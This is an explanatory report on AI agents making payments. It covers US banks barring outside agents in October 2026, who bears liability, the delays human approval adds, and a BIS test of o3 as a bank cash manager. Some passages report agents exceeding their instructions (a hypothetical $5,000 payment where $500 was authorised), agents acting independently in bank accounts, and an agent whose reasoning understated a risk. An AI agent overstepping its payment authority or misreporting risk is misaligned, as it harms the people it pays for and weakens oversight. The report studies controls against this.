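The objection also compares real rules with an ideal approver. A manager who sees only "Timber supplier, $4,200" on a phone will probably approve the payment. Human approval is better than the rules only when the person knows something that isn't in the records.

A manager may know that half of a timber delivery arrived damp and that the company intends to dispute the invoice. The company can use this knowledge without asking the manager about every payment. The manager marks the invoice as disputed in a record that the agent can read but not change, and the software refuses to pay it. If the manager forgets to mark it, the payment will be stopped only if it needs a person's approval and the person asked knows about the damp timber.

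An agent that can alter the records is a more serious problem. As a financial risk, PYMNTS worries more about how much access one agent has than about agents inventing numbers. An agent with access to procurement, accounting software and payments could add a thief to the supplier list, create a purchase order and pay a matching invoice. Comparing the records would not expose the fraud, because the same agent wrote all of them. The company must therefore allow only a person or a separate system to add suppliers or change account numbers. A person then approves each supplier once, instead of each payment, and can take a day to telephone the supplier without delaying other suppliers' invoices.

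Machine checks still let through wrong payments that break no rule but that a person would have recognised. A company can use the trial with old invoices to estimate how many there are. After the software has refused every draft that breaks a rule, a manager reviews the rest without knowing which ones are wrong. If the manager finds almost none of the remaining errors, having a person approve every payment would add little but delay. If the manager finds many, the company should ask how the manager recognised them, and either turn the answer into a rule or send that kind of payment to a person.

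## US banks that bar outside AI agents from moving money

A mandate is useful only if the customer's bank accepts payment orders from the agent that holds it. In October 2026, four large US financial firms said they would not let outside AI agents move customers' money. An outside agent is one that works for the customer and that the bank has neither built nor tested. The best-known example was Muse, a personal assistant that Meta launched in September. Muse users can connect their bank accounts through the financial technology company Plaid and get advice based on their balances, transactions and investments (Hong, 2026, *‘You don’t want rogue agents’*).

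### Four announcements in one week

JPMorgan Chase's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, spoke first, on the bank's results call on 13 October. He said that letting in just any outside agent was "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan", and that there could be thousands of rogue agents. A spokesperson told Fortune that the bank blocks any outside agent it detects trying to log in with a customer's credentials. The bank still supports open banking, in which customers authorise other companies to receive their account data.

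JPMorgan's block covers agents acting for retail customers, according to *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (Cohen, 2026). The block may therefore not affect the furniture maker's agent, which pays suppliers from a business account, but it would affect an agent the owner used to pay personal bills.

On 14 October, Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, told CNBC that the bank strongly believes "there should be a human in the loop to authorize money moving out" of a customer's account (Sunil, 2026, *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access*). The bank is limiting agents' access to consumer deposits while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. It is also working with agent developers to avoid cases where customers can't trace money an agent has moved (Albu, 2026, *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents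 from accessing accounts*).

Charles Schwab, a brokerage, followed on 15 October. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said Schwab blocks agents that try to log in as clients. Schwab lets some outside language models connect through a channel it controls, but it doesn't let them move money because of the risk "to the client and to the firm". EconoTimes' *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026) describes a limited trial that began with a single model.

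Citigroup's policy also became public that week, when the Financial Times reported that the bank does not let outside agents log in to accounts or make transactions on its digital banking platforms.

| Firm | What it bars outside agents from doing | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| JPMorgan Chase | Using retail customers' credentials to enter or act in their accounts | Data sharing through open banking |
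| Bank of America | Moving money out of consumer accounts on their own | Reading balances through authorised connections |
| Charles Schwab | Logging in as a client; moving money | Reading balances and research through a controlled connection; some trading |
| Citigroup | Logging in or making transactions on its digital platforms | Limited read-only access through approved providers |

Of the four banks, only Bank of America stated a general rule that a human should authorise money leaving an account. Moynihan's remark could mean that a person must approve each payment an agent proposes, or that a person must at some point have agreed to the arrangement. Banks already handle recurring payments the second way: a customer sets one up once, and the bank sends it every month without asking again. A signed mandate would satisfy only the second reading.

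Other firms set different limits. Since May, the brokerage Robinhood has let customers connect outside agents that trade shares and make credit card purchases without approval of each transaction, Cohen reports. In August, Scalable Capital in Germany opened its platform to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, but customers must approve each trade, and the assistants can't make payments or withdraw money.

### Agents already inside accounts

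A bank can block only the agents it detects, and an agent with a customer's password may look like the customer. On 22 October, Axios reported that large US banks were finding unauthorised agents in customers' accounts, and that some appeared to act independently of their users' instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). Morgan Stanley, one of the banks Axios named, said it had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, though it too had begun blocking outside agents.

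"Unauthorised" can mean that the bank has not approved an agent or that the agent has exceeded its customer's instructions. Madison Mills of Axios said in CBS News' *AI agents are roaming around consumers' bank accounts* (2026) that in many cases customers had given their passwords to agents the bank had not vetted. This broke the bank's terms, but the agents may have done what the customers wanted. An agent that exceeds its instructions is a more serious problem, but there is little evidence that this has happened in real bank accounts.

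Meta declined to tell Fortune whether Muse could still help with finances if more banks restricted agents. It pointed instead to Poppy, a standard it is developing with the AI company Sierra. Poppy would let a personal agent identify itself to a company and show that it has the customer's permission, so a bank could give the agent limited rights instead of blocking it. The standard would be less useful against an agent that logged in with a password without identifying itself.

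Albu cites an unnamed person who says Wall Street executives have contacted the Federal Reserve about the rapid growth in customers using agents for financial transactions. The Fed declined to comment. Albu also reports that regulators privately welcomed the banks' limits, and that officials think the law may need to be clearer about how a customer authorises an agent and who is liable for its mistakes.

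### The case that banks fear losses and unsettled liability

Wurster gave the fullest explanation for the restrictions. He says in the Chinese report *划清界限* (金融界, 2026) that neither the firm nor the client controls an outside agent, and that nobody has a clear answer about who is responsible when something goes wrong. Dimon said on JPMorgan's call that people who use these tools should understand the risks and know that liability shifts, according to the translated transcript in 金融界's *摩根大通(JPM.US)Q3电话会* (2026).

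The worry about control predates Muse. Pape (2026), in *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*, reported that two industry leaders told a banking conference in June that banks had not built their fraud and identity controls for software acting as the customer. Businesses with no deposits to protect have also restricted agents. Delta Air Lines, for example, no longer lets customers book flights through them. This is only weak support for the safety explanation, because airlines also have commercial reasons for wanting customers to book directly.

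The banks have not published figures for money lost to customers' agents, and the number of attempts at Schwab is small. Wurster said on 28 October that a particular agent might try to log in 30, 40 or 50 times a week. He thinks few clients want to hand their credentials to an agent. For Schwab at least, the ban is mostly a precaution in case these attempts become more common.

The four firms spoke of rogue agents, liability, control and the safety of accounts. None gave irrevocability as a reason for its limits or mentioned instant payments. The limits apply on any payment network, so they would stop an agent from sending even an ACH payment that the customer might still be able to reverse.

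Irrevocability may still lie behind the concern about liability, because who bears a loss matters more when the money is unlikely to be recovered. But Bank of America said its limit would last while it develops liability protocols, and JPMorgan is building tools to protect customers before it lets outside agents operate in its systems. Liability protocols would settle who pays for a mistake but would not make an instant payment easier to recover, so they alone would not remove the banks' objection if it were mainly about irrevocability.

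### The case that banks are protecting cheap deposits

Many people leave money in checking accounts that pay almost no interest. An agent could look for a better rate every day and move whatever its owner didn't need for bills. Albu reports that US lenders have raised this possibility with regulators.

The chief economist of Apollo, an investment firm, warned that AI assistants could automatically move household cash into accounts paying 3.3 to 5 percent, while the average US checking account pays 0.1 percent. On a balance of $10,000, the customer would earn $330 to $500 a year instead of $10.

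JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest, equal to 16 percent of their liabilities. Paying 3 percent on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined annual earnings. The cost would be similar if customers withdrew the money and the banks had to replace it by borrowing at 3 percent.

The $47 billion is what the banks would lose if they had to pay more on every dollar of deposits. Customers need some of this money for everyday payments, and many would not use an agent. If a quarter of the deposits were affected, the cost would be about $12 billion, which is still a strong reason to resist outside agents. Apollo's economist also saw a wider danger, because banks use cheap deposits to fund loans.

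The concern extends to Britain. McKinsey has said that £700 billion could leave low-interest accounts there, according to The Business Index's newsletter *Jamie Dimon Warns Savers Off the AI Bots That Threaten Bank Profits* (2026), which discusses whether Dimon's warning was a public service or a defence of bank profits. Schwab's shares fell more than 6 percent in one session on investors' fears about Muse.

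On the October call, JPMorgan's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, described personal agents as a combination of customers looking for higher yields and competition from financial technology companies, both old pressures. He said JPMorgan's strategy is to be a customer's main bank, not to chase every dollar that customers might move for a better rate. He also said the bank had recently begun a small pilot of Smart Cash, which PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) describes as the bank's own cash sweep, a service that moves idle money automatically.

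Transfers between a customer's own accounts offer a test of the two explanations. Suppose the furniture maker's owner has $10,000 in a checking account at one bank and a savings account at another. If an agent moves too much into savings, the owner still has the money and can send it back. The recovery rate is close to 100 percent, so by the earlier loss formula, reviewing these transfers afterward would work better than requiring approval beforehand. However, these transfers also pose the greatest threat to cheap deposits.

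A bank worried only about losses could therefore let agents move money between accounts it has confirmed belong to the same person. None of the four firms has announced such an exception, which fits the deposit explanation, although there are also innocent reasons not to offer one. Confirming who owns an account at another bank takes work, and a thief could trick an agent into opening an account the thief controls. Bank of America's worry that customers will lose track of their money would also apply to an agent that spread savings across several banks.

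Banks still let agents read balances, which suggests that they aren't barring transfers to hold on to deposits. An agent that can read balances can tell its owner that $10,000 is earning $10 a year and name a better account, so a bank that wanted to keep customers from noticing would have more reason to block the data. But many customers will never act on this advice, while an agent with permission to make transfers would act every time. Requiring a person to authorise each transfer could therefore protect both customers from mistakes and banks from losing deposits.

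The public evidence doesn't show whether these banks bar outside agents for safety, to keep deposits, or both. The size of the deposits at stake is a reason to examine the safety argument closely, but it doesn't make the argument false. A better test will be possible once Bank of America has its liability rules. If a developer agreed to cover its agent's mistakes and the bank still refused transfers to the customer's own savings account at another institution, the deposit explanation would be much more convincing.

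### Who pays when an agent exceeds its instructions

Suppose the owner gives a personal agent a bank login and tells it to pay a plumber up to $500. The agent sends $5,000 as an instant payment, and the plumber refuses to return the difference. As described earlier, Regulation E may not entitle the owner to a refund. The bank sees a valid order but can't see the owner's $500 limit.

A panel at the November conference of The Clearing House, which runs RTP, discussed how banks could verify what shoppers had delegated to software, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). An enforcement attorney from New York said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions.

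The attorney's proposal differs sharply from Dimon's warning to customers and is closer to the view of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He told a House committee on 15 September that AI laboratories should not have immunity from liability, according to 东方财富网's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026). No federal law fully settles how developers, users and the companies that deploy agents should divide such losses, according to the same report.

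There is a good argument for making the provider pay. The provider usually has the record of what the owner asked for and, unlike the bank or the owner, can fix a fault for all its customers at once. Having to pay the plumber's extra $4,500 would also give it a reason to test the agent before giving the agent access to payments.

The proposal is harder to apply when the instruction was vague. An owner who wrote "sort out the plumber" might later insist it meant $500, and the provider would have to show that $5,000 was a reasonable reading. Some owners run freely available models on their own computers, so there may be no provider to cover the loss. A small provider could also fail before paying its customers' claims.

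A provider that had to cover these losses would probably ask customers to confirm large payments. The confirmation might catch the mistake, and it would be evidence if the customer complained later. Liability could thus lead to human approval without a rule requiring it. Many customers may not mind, since PYMNTS found that consumers want an agent to ask permission before it completes a purchase.

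The payment method also affects who bears the loss when an agent makes a mistake. The panel discussed how credit and debit cards give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, so the same mistake could cost a customer more on one card than on the other. After an instant payment, the customer may only be able to request the money's return.

Another concern at the conference was that an agent sent to buy a $60 pair of shoes may get a login that gives it access to the customer's whole bank account. The customer could limit the possible loss, whoever is liable for it, by giving the agent a separate account that holds $100 and can't draw on the customer's other accounts.

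### Whether banks hold their own agents to the same rule

The October limits depend mainly on who controls the agent. Dimon said on the call that JPMorgan already uses agents internally and will use them to serve customers, but he did not say that a person would have to approve each payment those agents start. Citi's stated policy likewise covers only third-party agents and assistants.

Schwab has been more cautious with its own assistant, Charley, which it introduced in September. Charley will begin with information and administrative tasks and will not trade, according to InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026). Wurster expects AI to help clients research shares and prepare trades, but thinks financial decisions without human approval are too risky. Still, some Schwab clients trade through language models and programming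 interfaces, and Wurster said their number is growing.

Taken literally, Moynihan's remark would also cover Bank of America's own agents, because it is about money leaving a customer's account and makes no exception for software the bank runs. But he was answering questions about outside agents, and the bank has not said whether the rule applies to its own.

Banks have sound reasons to treat their own agents differently from outside ones. A bank can test its own agent, restrict its tools, keep its records and switch it off. It doesn't need the customer's password, and it will struggle to blame anyone else for its agent's mistakes. These advantages address most of Wurster's points about control and liability.

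They don't make the bank's agent better at reading an invoice, and the recipient of a mistaken instant payment is no more likely to return it because a bank's software sent it. The bank's agent therefore needs a check before execution as much as Muse does. If the bank is willing to let software make that check, it objects to outside agents because of who runs them, and having a person approve each payment is only one way to meet that objection.

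## How long approval takes and what the delay costs

The delay from human approval depends mainly on how many payments need it and when the approvers work. Suppose a large company's treasury department uses an agent that proposes 3,000 instant payments a day, at a steady rate around the clock, and a person needs three minutes to check each one.

### Approving every payment or only a few

If every payment needs approval, the agent creates 125 requests an hour, which take 375 minutes to check. That is work for 6.25 people, so at least seven approvers must be on duty around the clock. With eight-hour shifts and five-day weeks, the company needs about 30 employees to cover this, before allowing for holidays and illness.

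If only 4 percent of payments need approval, the agent creates five requests an hour. A single approver is then busy for 15 minutes of each hour, or a quarter of the time. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the average approval time:

*W = s / (1 − ρ)*

Here *W* is the average approval time including the decision, *s* is the average time needed to check a payment, and *ρ* is the share of the time that the approver is busy. With *s* = 3 minutes and *ρ* = 0.25, *W* is four minutes. On average, a request waits one minute while the approver finishes earlier ones, and the decision then takes three minutes.

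The formula assumes that one approver is always on duty and takes requests in the order they arrive. It also assumes that requests come at random and independently of each other, and that check times follow an exponential distribution, in which most checks are short and a few take much longer. This last assumption matters little here, because the average would fall only to 3.5 minutes if every check took exactly three minutes.

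Whether requests arrive independently of one another matters more. An agent that works through the day's invoices in one go might send all 120 requests at 9 a.m. The approver would need six hours to get through them, and requests would wait about three hours for approval on average.

The approval time also rises steeply as the approver gets busier:

| Share of payments needing approval | Requests per hour | Share of time the approver is busy | Average approval time |
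|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5 | 25% | 4 minutes |
| 8% | 10 | 50% | 6 minutes |
| 12% | 15 | 75% | 12 minutes |
| 15% | 18.75 | 94% | 48 minutes |
| 16% | 20 | 100% | The queue keeps growing |

The same effect applies to the seven approvers who check everything. They can keep up, but they are busy 89 percent of the time, and approval takes 5.8 minutes on average. An eighth approver cuts the average to 3.7 minutes.

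A company that requires human approval for a fixed percentage of payments will need more approvers as its agent makes more payments. *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure* (Munday, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, describes a possible future in which agents make more payments, faster and in smaller amounts. If the 3,000 payments became 30,000 and 4 percent still needed approval, the company would need at least three approvers on duty instead of one. A threshold based on the amount would add fewer approvals, because many of the new payments would be too small to reach it.

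### Nights and weekends

Few companies will pay someone to work all night to review five requests an hour. At the earlier rate of $3 for three minutes, or $60 an hour, round-the-clock cover costs $1,440 a day, or $12 for each of the 120 approvals. That equals what approval saved on the average $20,000 payment in the earlier example.

If the approvers work only eight hours a day, two thirds of the requests arrive while nobody is there. These wait eight hours on average before anyone can start on them. By morning, 80 requests have built up, which is four hours of work for one person. Including the time to clear this backlog, the average approval time for all 120 requests is about seven hours. A payment proposed between 5 p.m. on Friday and 9 a.m. on Monday waits 32 hours on average.

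Human approval delays the start of an instant payment, but once the approver agrees, the money still arrives within seconds, at any hour, without waiting for the next batch. With an approver on duty, a payment that needs approval takes about four minutes from proposal to arrival, still much faster than ACH. If approvers are in the office only during the day, a payment proposed in the evening may arrive no sooner than one sent by ACH the next morning.

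### Which payments can wait

Whether four minutes or eight hours matters depends on when the recipient needs the money:

| Payment | When the money has to arrive | Four-minute approval | Approval the next morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase at a till | While the customer stands there | Too slow | Too slow |
| Collateral for a trade that is losing money | By a deadline, perhaps within the hour | Usually fast enough | Too late if the deadline is tonight |
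| Missing wages, discovered on Friday evening | That evening | Fast enough | The worker goes without |
| Invoice due in two weeks | By the due date | Fast enough | Fast enough |

All three urgent payments need a transfer that takes seconds, but only the purchase at a till also needs a decision within seconds, and the shopper is there to make it. The collateral and wage payments need an approver who can be reached out of hours. If the collateral is due in ten minutes, even the four-minute average is risky, because under the formula's assumptions about 8 percent of approvals take longer than ten minutes.

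KeyBank's *RTP Send Payment*, a US bank's product page, suggests similar urgent uses, such as insurance payouts and emergency payments at weekends. It also suggests paying suppliers "just in time", which doesn't always require fast approval. The furniture maker may want to keep its $20,000 until the afternoon the invoice is due, but it has known about the invoice for weeks, and a manager can approve the payment on any of those days.

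Individual approval is harder to justify when an agent buys data for a fraction of a cent while working on a task. The agent may need the data within seconds, and three minutes of a manager's time would cost far more than the purchase. A small prepaid balance is a better safeguard for such payments than individual approval.

### How banks and treasury products handle approval

Some products already let companies require a person to approve an instant payment before it is sent. Increase, a US company that connects businesses to payment networks, lets customers hold an RTP payment until another member of their team approves it. That person may be the last to look at the payment, because RTP, unlike wires, has no "culture of manual intervention", according to Increase's *Overview of Real-Time Payments*. In the euro area, the ten-second limit starts when the bank receives the order, so the approval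 has to come before that.

Products differ in how many payments a person must approve. When a company activates J.P. Morgan's dual control for transactions, a second user must approve everything except loan advances, loan payments and transfers between J.P. Morgan accounts. An agent that proposed 3,000 payments a day under this setting would keep the seven approvers busy. The British private bank Coutts lets a company vary the requirement by amount and type of payment, so that one user can approve transfers between accounts but needs a second person for other payments.

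Treasury software can require approval for only some payments. An example rule in Modern Treasury's *Approval Rules Overview* sends any payment above $1,000,000 to a member of the finance team. The payment then has the status "needs_approval", and the software can't send it to the bank until at least one person approves it, according to the company's *Payment Order Statuses*.

Modern Treasury's *Creating an Approval Rule for Payment Orders* suggests another rule, which requires a person to review payments created by hand. That makes sense if software only follows fixed instructions, because people then make most of the unpredictable mistakes. A company with an AI agent may instead need a person to review the payments the agent creates. It also needs to set the rule before the agent starts work, because a changed rule affects only new payments. A manager who tightens the rule after finding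 an error would have to search separately for wrong orders already in the system.

Some banks apply extra checks to new recipients. PayRecs' *Recipient First Use* describes an option that requires bank staff to approve a company's first payment to any recipient, after the company's users have approved it. Chase's *Standard ACH, Same-Day ACH and Real-Time Payments* (2022) describes an earlier check, in which the bank screens each new payee. If the payee fails the first screening, the company can't pay them during a review that may take 48 hours. That would be too long for an urgent payment to a new payee, but the furniture maker could add a new timber supplier when it signs the contract, weeks before the first invoice. Ulster Bank's *Security settings and payment limits on Bankline* (2026) describes a related control that requires two people to be involved in managing saved payment templates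 and bulk payment lists.

Approval by phone shortens the wait outside office hours. Companies approved $1.2 trillion of payments in 2025 through the phone app for CashPro, Bank of America's platform for businesses, according to the bank's *CashPro App Usage Rises 20%* (2026). The app alerts approvers directly, which the bank considers faster and harder to fake than email. A treasury manager at Highgate Hotels said he uses the app to check and release expected payments when he is away from his laptop.

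The $1.2 trillion covers more than instant payments, and Bank of America did not report how long users took to respond. If a manager on call answered a night-time alert within ten minutes and then took three minutes to decide, approval would take at most 13 minutes instead of several hours. The check might be worse, though. The hotel manager was expecting the payments he describes, whereas somebody woken at 3 a.m. by an agent's proposal has to find out what it is for, probably on a small screen.

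The company can avoid the delay for payments with a known due date by approving them early. KeyBank's *Two rails. One powerful payments engine*, updated in February 2026, recommends RTP to customers who want to schedule payments and release the money at the exact moment it is due. If the timber invoice is due on Friday at 4 p.m., a manager can approve it on Wednesday, and a program can release the payment on Friday. Just before release, the program should check whether the supplier has changed its account or the company has disputed the invoice since Wednesday.

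A company can send doubtful payments through a slower system. KeyBank advises customers to choose a wire when they expect regulatory review or compliance checks, and its payment records include a status for transactions still under review. A wire allows more time for questions before execution, but it is also irrevocable. ACH gives the sender hours before the file goes out and a limited right of reversal. J.P. Morgan's *ACH Payments Go-To Guide* covers standard ACH, same-day ACH and real-time payments in one service, so a company could have its agent use ACH by default and request an instant payment only when the due date requires it.

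Slower systems have daily cut-offs, which are a drawback for approvers. The US bank Walden Mutual requires users to approve ACH payments and wires by 3 p.m., according to its *Dual Authorization User Guide*. An approval that comes ten minutes late can therefore delay the payment until the next business day, whereas it would delay an instant payment by only ten minutes. Requiring human approval may therefore make instant payments more useful to a company.

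### How a late payment can leave others short of cash

Davidovic and Tourpe argue that when software optimises payment flows as a whole, a delay for human approval could make hedging less effective and increase liquidity risk, the risk that a bank or company runs short of money it can use immediately. They cite the Bank of England's (2026) summary of three roundtables with regulated firms, which offers little support for this argument. The summary records that the rise of agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop, but does not discuss payment delays or liquidity.

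Research on payments between banks supports the argument better. Many large payments go through real-time gross settlement systems, such as Fedwire, which settle each payment individually. Aldasoro and Desai (2025), in *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, explain that banks can borrow from the central bank during the day against collateral, but this is costly, so they try to fund outgoing payments with incoming ones. If a bank starts with too little money, its payments have to wait, which leaves other banks waiting too. In an extreme case, the system gridlocks because each bank needs another to pay first.

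A single delay matters more when banks hold little spare money. *A competitive multi-agent model of interbank payment systems* (2007) describes earlier research which found that when liquidity is low, banks' settlements depend on one another. The timing of payments then depends on the payment queues and is largely unpredictable. When liquidity is plentiful, a late payment affects only the two parties involved.

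Instant payments can create a similar problem at weekends. According to Increase, each RTP bank funds its customers' payments from a balance in a shared account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Suppose a bank starts Saturday with a balance of $50 million and expects to send $80 million and receive $60 million before Monday. If $40 million of the incoming payments wait for approval until Monday, the bank has only $70 million to send. It must find another $10 million or reject some of its customers' payments.

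Delayed approval can leave the recipient short of money, who may not know the payment needs approval. The sender keeps the money in its account until someone approves the payment, so a company deciding whether to staff its approval desk at weekends will tend to ignore the delay's effect on recipients.

The average amount of money waiting for approval is the daily value of payments that need approval multiplied by the average approval time in days. If the 120 payments average $100,000 each, $12 million a day needs approval. When approval takes four minutes, about $33,000 is waiting on average. If approvers are in the office only eight hours a day, the average amount waiting is about $3.6 million.

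Lost interest is a small part of the cost of a delay. At 5 percent annual interest, delaying a $10 million payment by four minutes costs about $4, and delaying it by eight hours costs about $460. Missing a deadline can cost much more. If the payment was collateral, the other party might close the trade at a loss to the sender. If the payment was for foreign currency that a company needed to cover a bill, the delay would weaken the company's hedge because the exchange rate could move while the payment waited.

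Approval queues could also grow suddenly. If a fraud alarm made a checkpoint such as SAFR escalate all of the agent's payments instead of 4 percent, requests would jump from five an hour to 125, and a single approver can handle only 20. After one hour, the backlog would take more than five hours to clear. The February edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) records a related concern from members of the advisory group that a kill switch used to shut down a faulty system might also impede payments across the financial system.

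These risks are a reason to approve large, predictable payments early and to have someone on call for payments with deadlines. They are a weaker reason to drop human approval, because a mistaken $10 million payment that nobody can recover also leaves the sender short of cash.

### An AI agent as cash manager

If people are too slow to manage these flows payment by payment, software might do it. Aldasoro and Desai tested this for the Bank for International Settlements by telling o3, an OpenAI reasoning model with no special training for the task, to act as a bank's cash manager in a large-value payment system. They described each scenario in a few sentences, asked the model what it would do, and ran each scenario ten times in separate sessions.

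| Situation | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting. An urgent $10 payment may come next. | Delay both $1 payments | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10, with $1 and $2 payments waiting. It has a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next. | Send $1 and hold $2 | 9 of 10 |
| The bank must decide how much money to set aside at a cost of 1.5%. It has a $5 payment to make now and a 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment next. It has a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each period. | Set aside $5 | 8 of 10 |

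The answers to the first question did not change when the amounts rose to thousands, millions or billions of dollars, and they barely changed with the odds of the urgent payment arriving. The agent delayed both small payments in all ten runs even when those odds were only 0.5 percent. Aldasoro and Desai treat this as a sign of consistent caution. But at those odds, a bank that followed this policy would delay its small payments 200 times, on average, for each urgent payment that arrived, so replacing a human approver with a cautious agent would not necessarily reduce delays.

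Aldasoro and Desai acknowledge that the second answer was not the best available. Sending the $2 payment instead of the $1 payment would have moved more money at the same risk, because in either case the bank could cover the urgent $10 payment only if the expected $2 arrived.

In the third scenario, the agent's recommendation to set aside $5 was sensible, but its reasoning understated the risk. A reviewer who checked only the recommendation would have missed the error. The agent put the chance of having to borrow at 0.045 percent because it considered only the case in which both incoming payments failed. The $5 set aside and the two incoming payments add up to exactly the $15 the bank might owe, so the bank would be short if either payment failed. The chance of that happening when the urgent payment also arrives is about 1.8 percent, 40 times the agent's figure.

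The agent took about 5, 10 and 55 seconds to answer the three questions, all faster than a three-minute human check. A company can run many copies of a model at once, so requests need not queue. But 55 seconds exceeds the time limits of both FedNow and SEPA Instant, so an AI check of this kind would also have to happen before the bank sends or receives the order.

Aldasoro and Desai then had ChatGPT's agent mode fill in an online multiple-choice form by itself. Some questions described unusual orders, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who normally sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent tended to ask for human intervention when fraud or operational error was possible. Selective approval should work this way, although a jump of at least tenfold is easy to spot.

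The experiment used invented situations with round numbers, and no money moved. It involved only one agent, so it couldn't show whether many banks' agents would hold back payments at the same time and cause the gridlock they were trying to avoid. No human cash managers answered the same questions for comparison. The working paper's question is whether an agent "can perform" this work. In the journal version, *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, Aldasoro and Desai ask more cautiously whether AI models "can assist with" it, which better fits the experiment's design and results.

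### What practitioners think of unattended payments

Regulators and bankers in Britain increasingly doubt that people can approve everything agents do. In *Agents of change*, a June speech for the Bank of England, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a person to oversee each step an agent takes is "unlikely to be realistic". She suggested that more sophisticated governance and accountability might be needed, and named consent, disputes and liability as the main questions for payments by agents.

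Members of the Bank's AI advisory group, who come from banks, technology companies and universities, reached a similar view that month. The June edition of the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) records their observation that firms rely widely on a human in the loop but that this may not be practical everywhere. They suggested more testing of how systems respond to unexpected inputs and discussed execution boundaries, which are controls that separate a model's reasoning from the actions a system takes. The Bank of England reported that participants in the earlier roundtables also wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails. Many of these people work for firms that would save money by automating approvals, though those firms would also bear some of the losses if the automation failed.

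Others are reluctant to give up control of payments in particular. Cécile De Sousa, chief operating officer for Asia-Pacific at the French bank Natixis, called payments "the most critical level of bank functions" in comments quoted by TechRound. She finds it hard to imagine a bank relying completely on agents, or even having staff supervise large numbers of them. Her doubt about supervision also applies to approving only the riskiest payments, because one person would then be responsible for thousands of decisions and see only a few.

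Munday points out that a person or company always deploys the agent and remains legally responsible for what it does. That answers part of De Sousa's concern, because someone is still responsible when no one approves a payment. But it doesn't give them time to act. In the example above, 2,880 payments a day go out without a person's approval, or two a minute. If the agent starts making the same mistake in every payment and none of them triggers a review, a supervisor who takes 15 minutes to notice will be too late to stop 30 of them.
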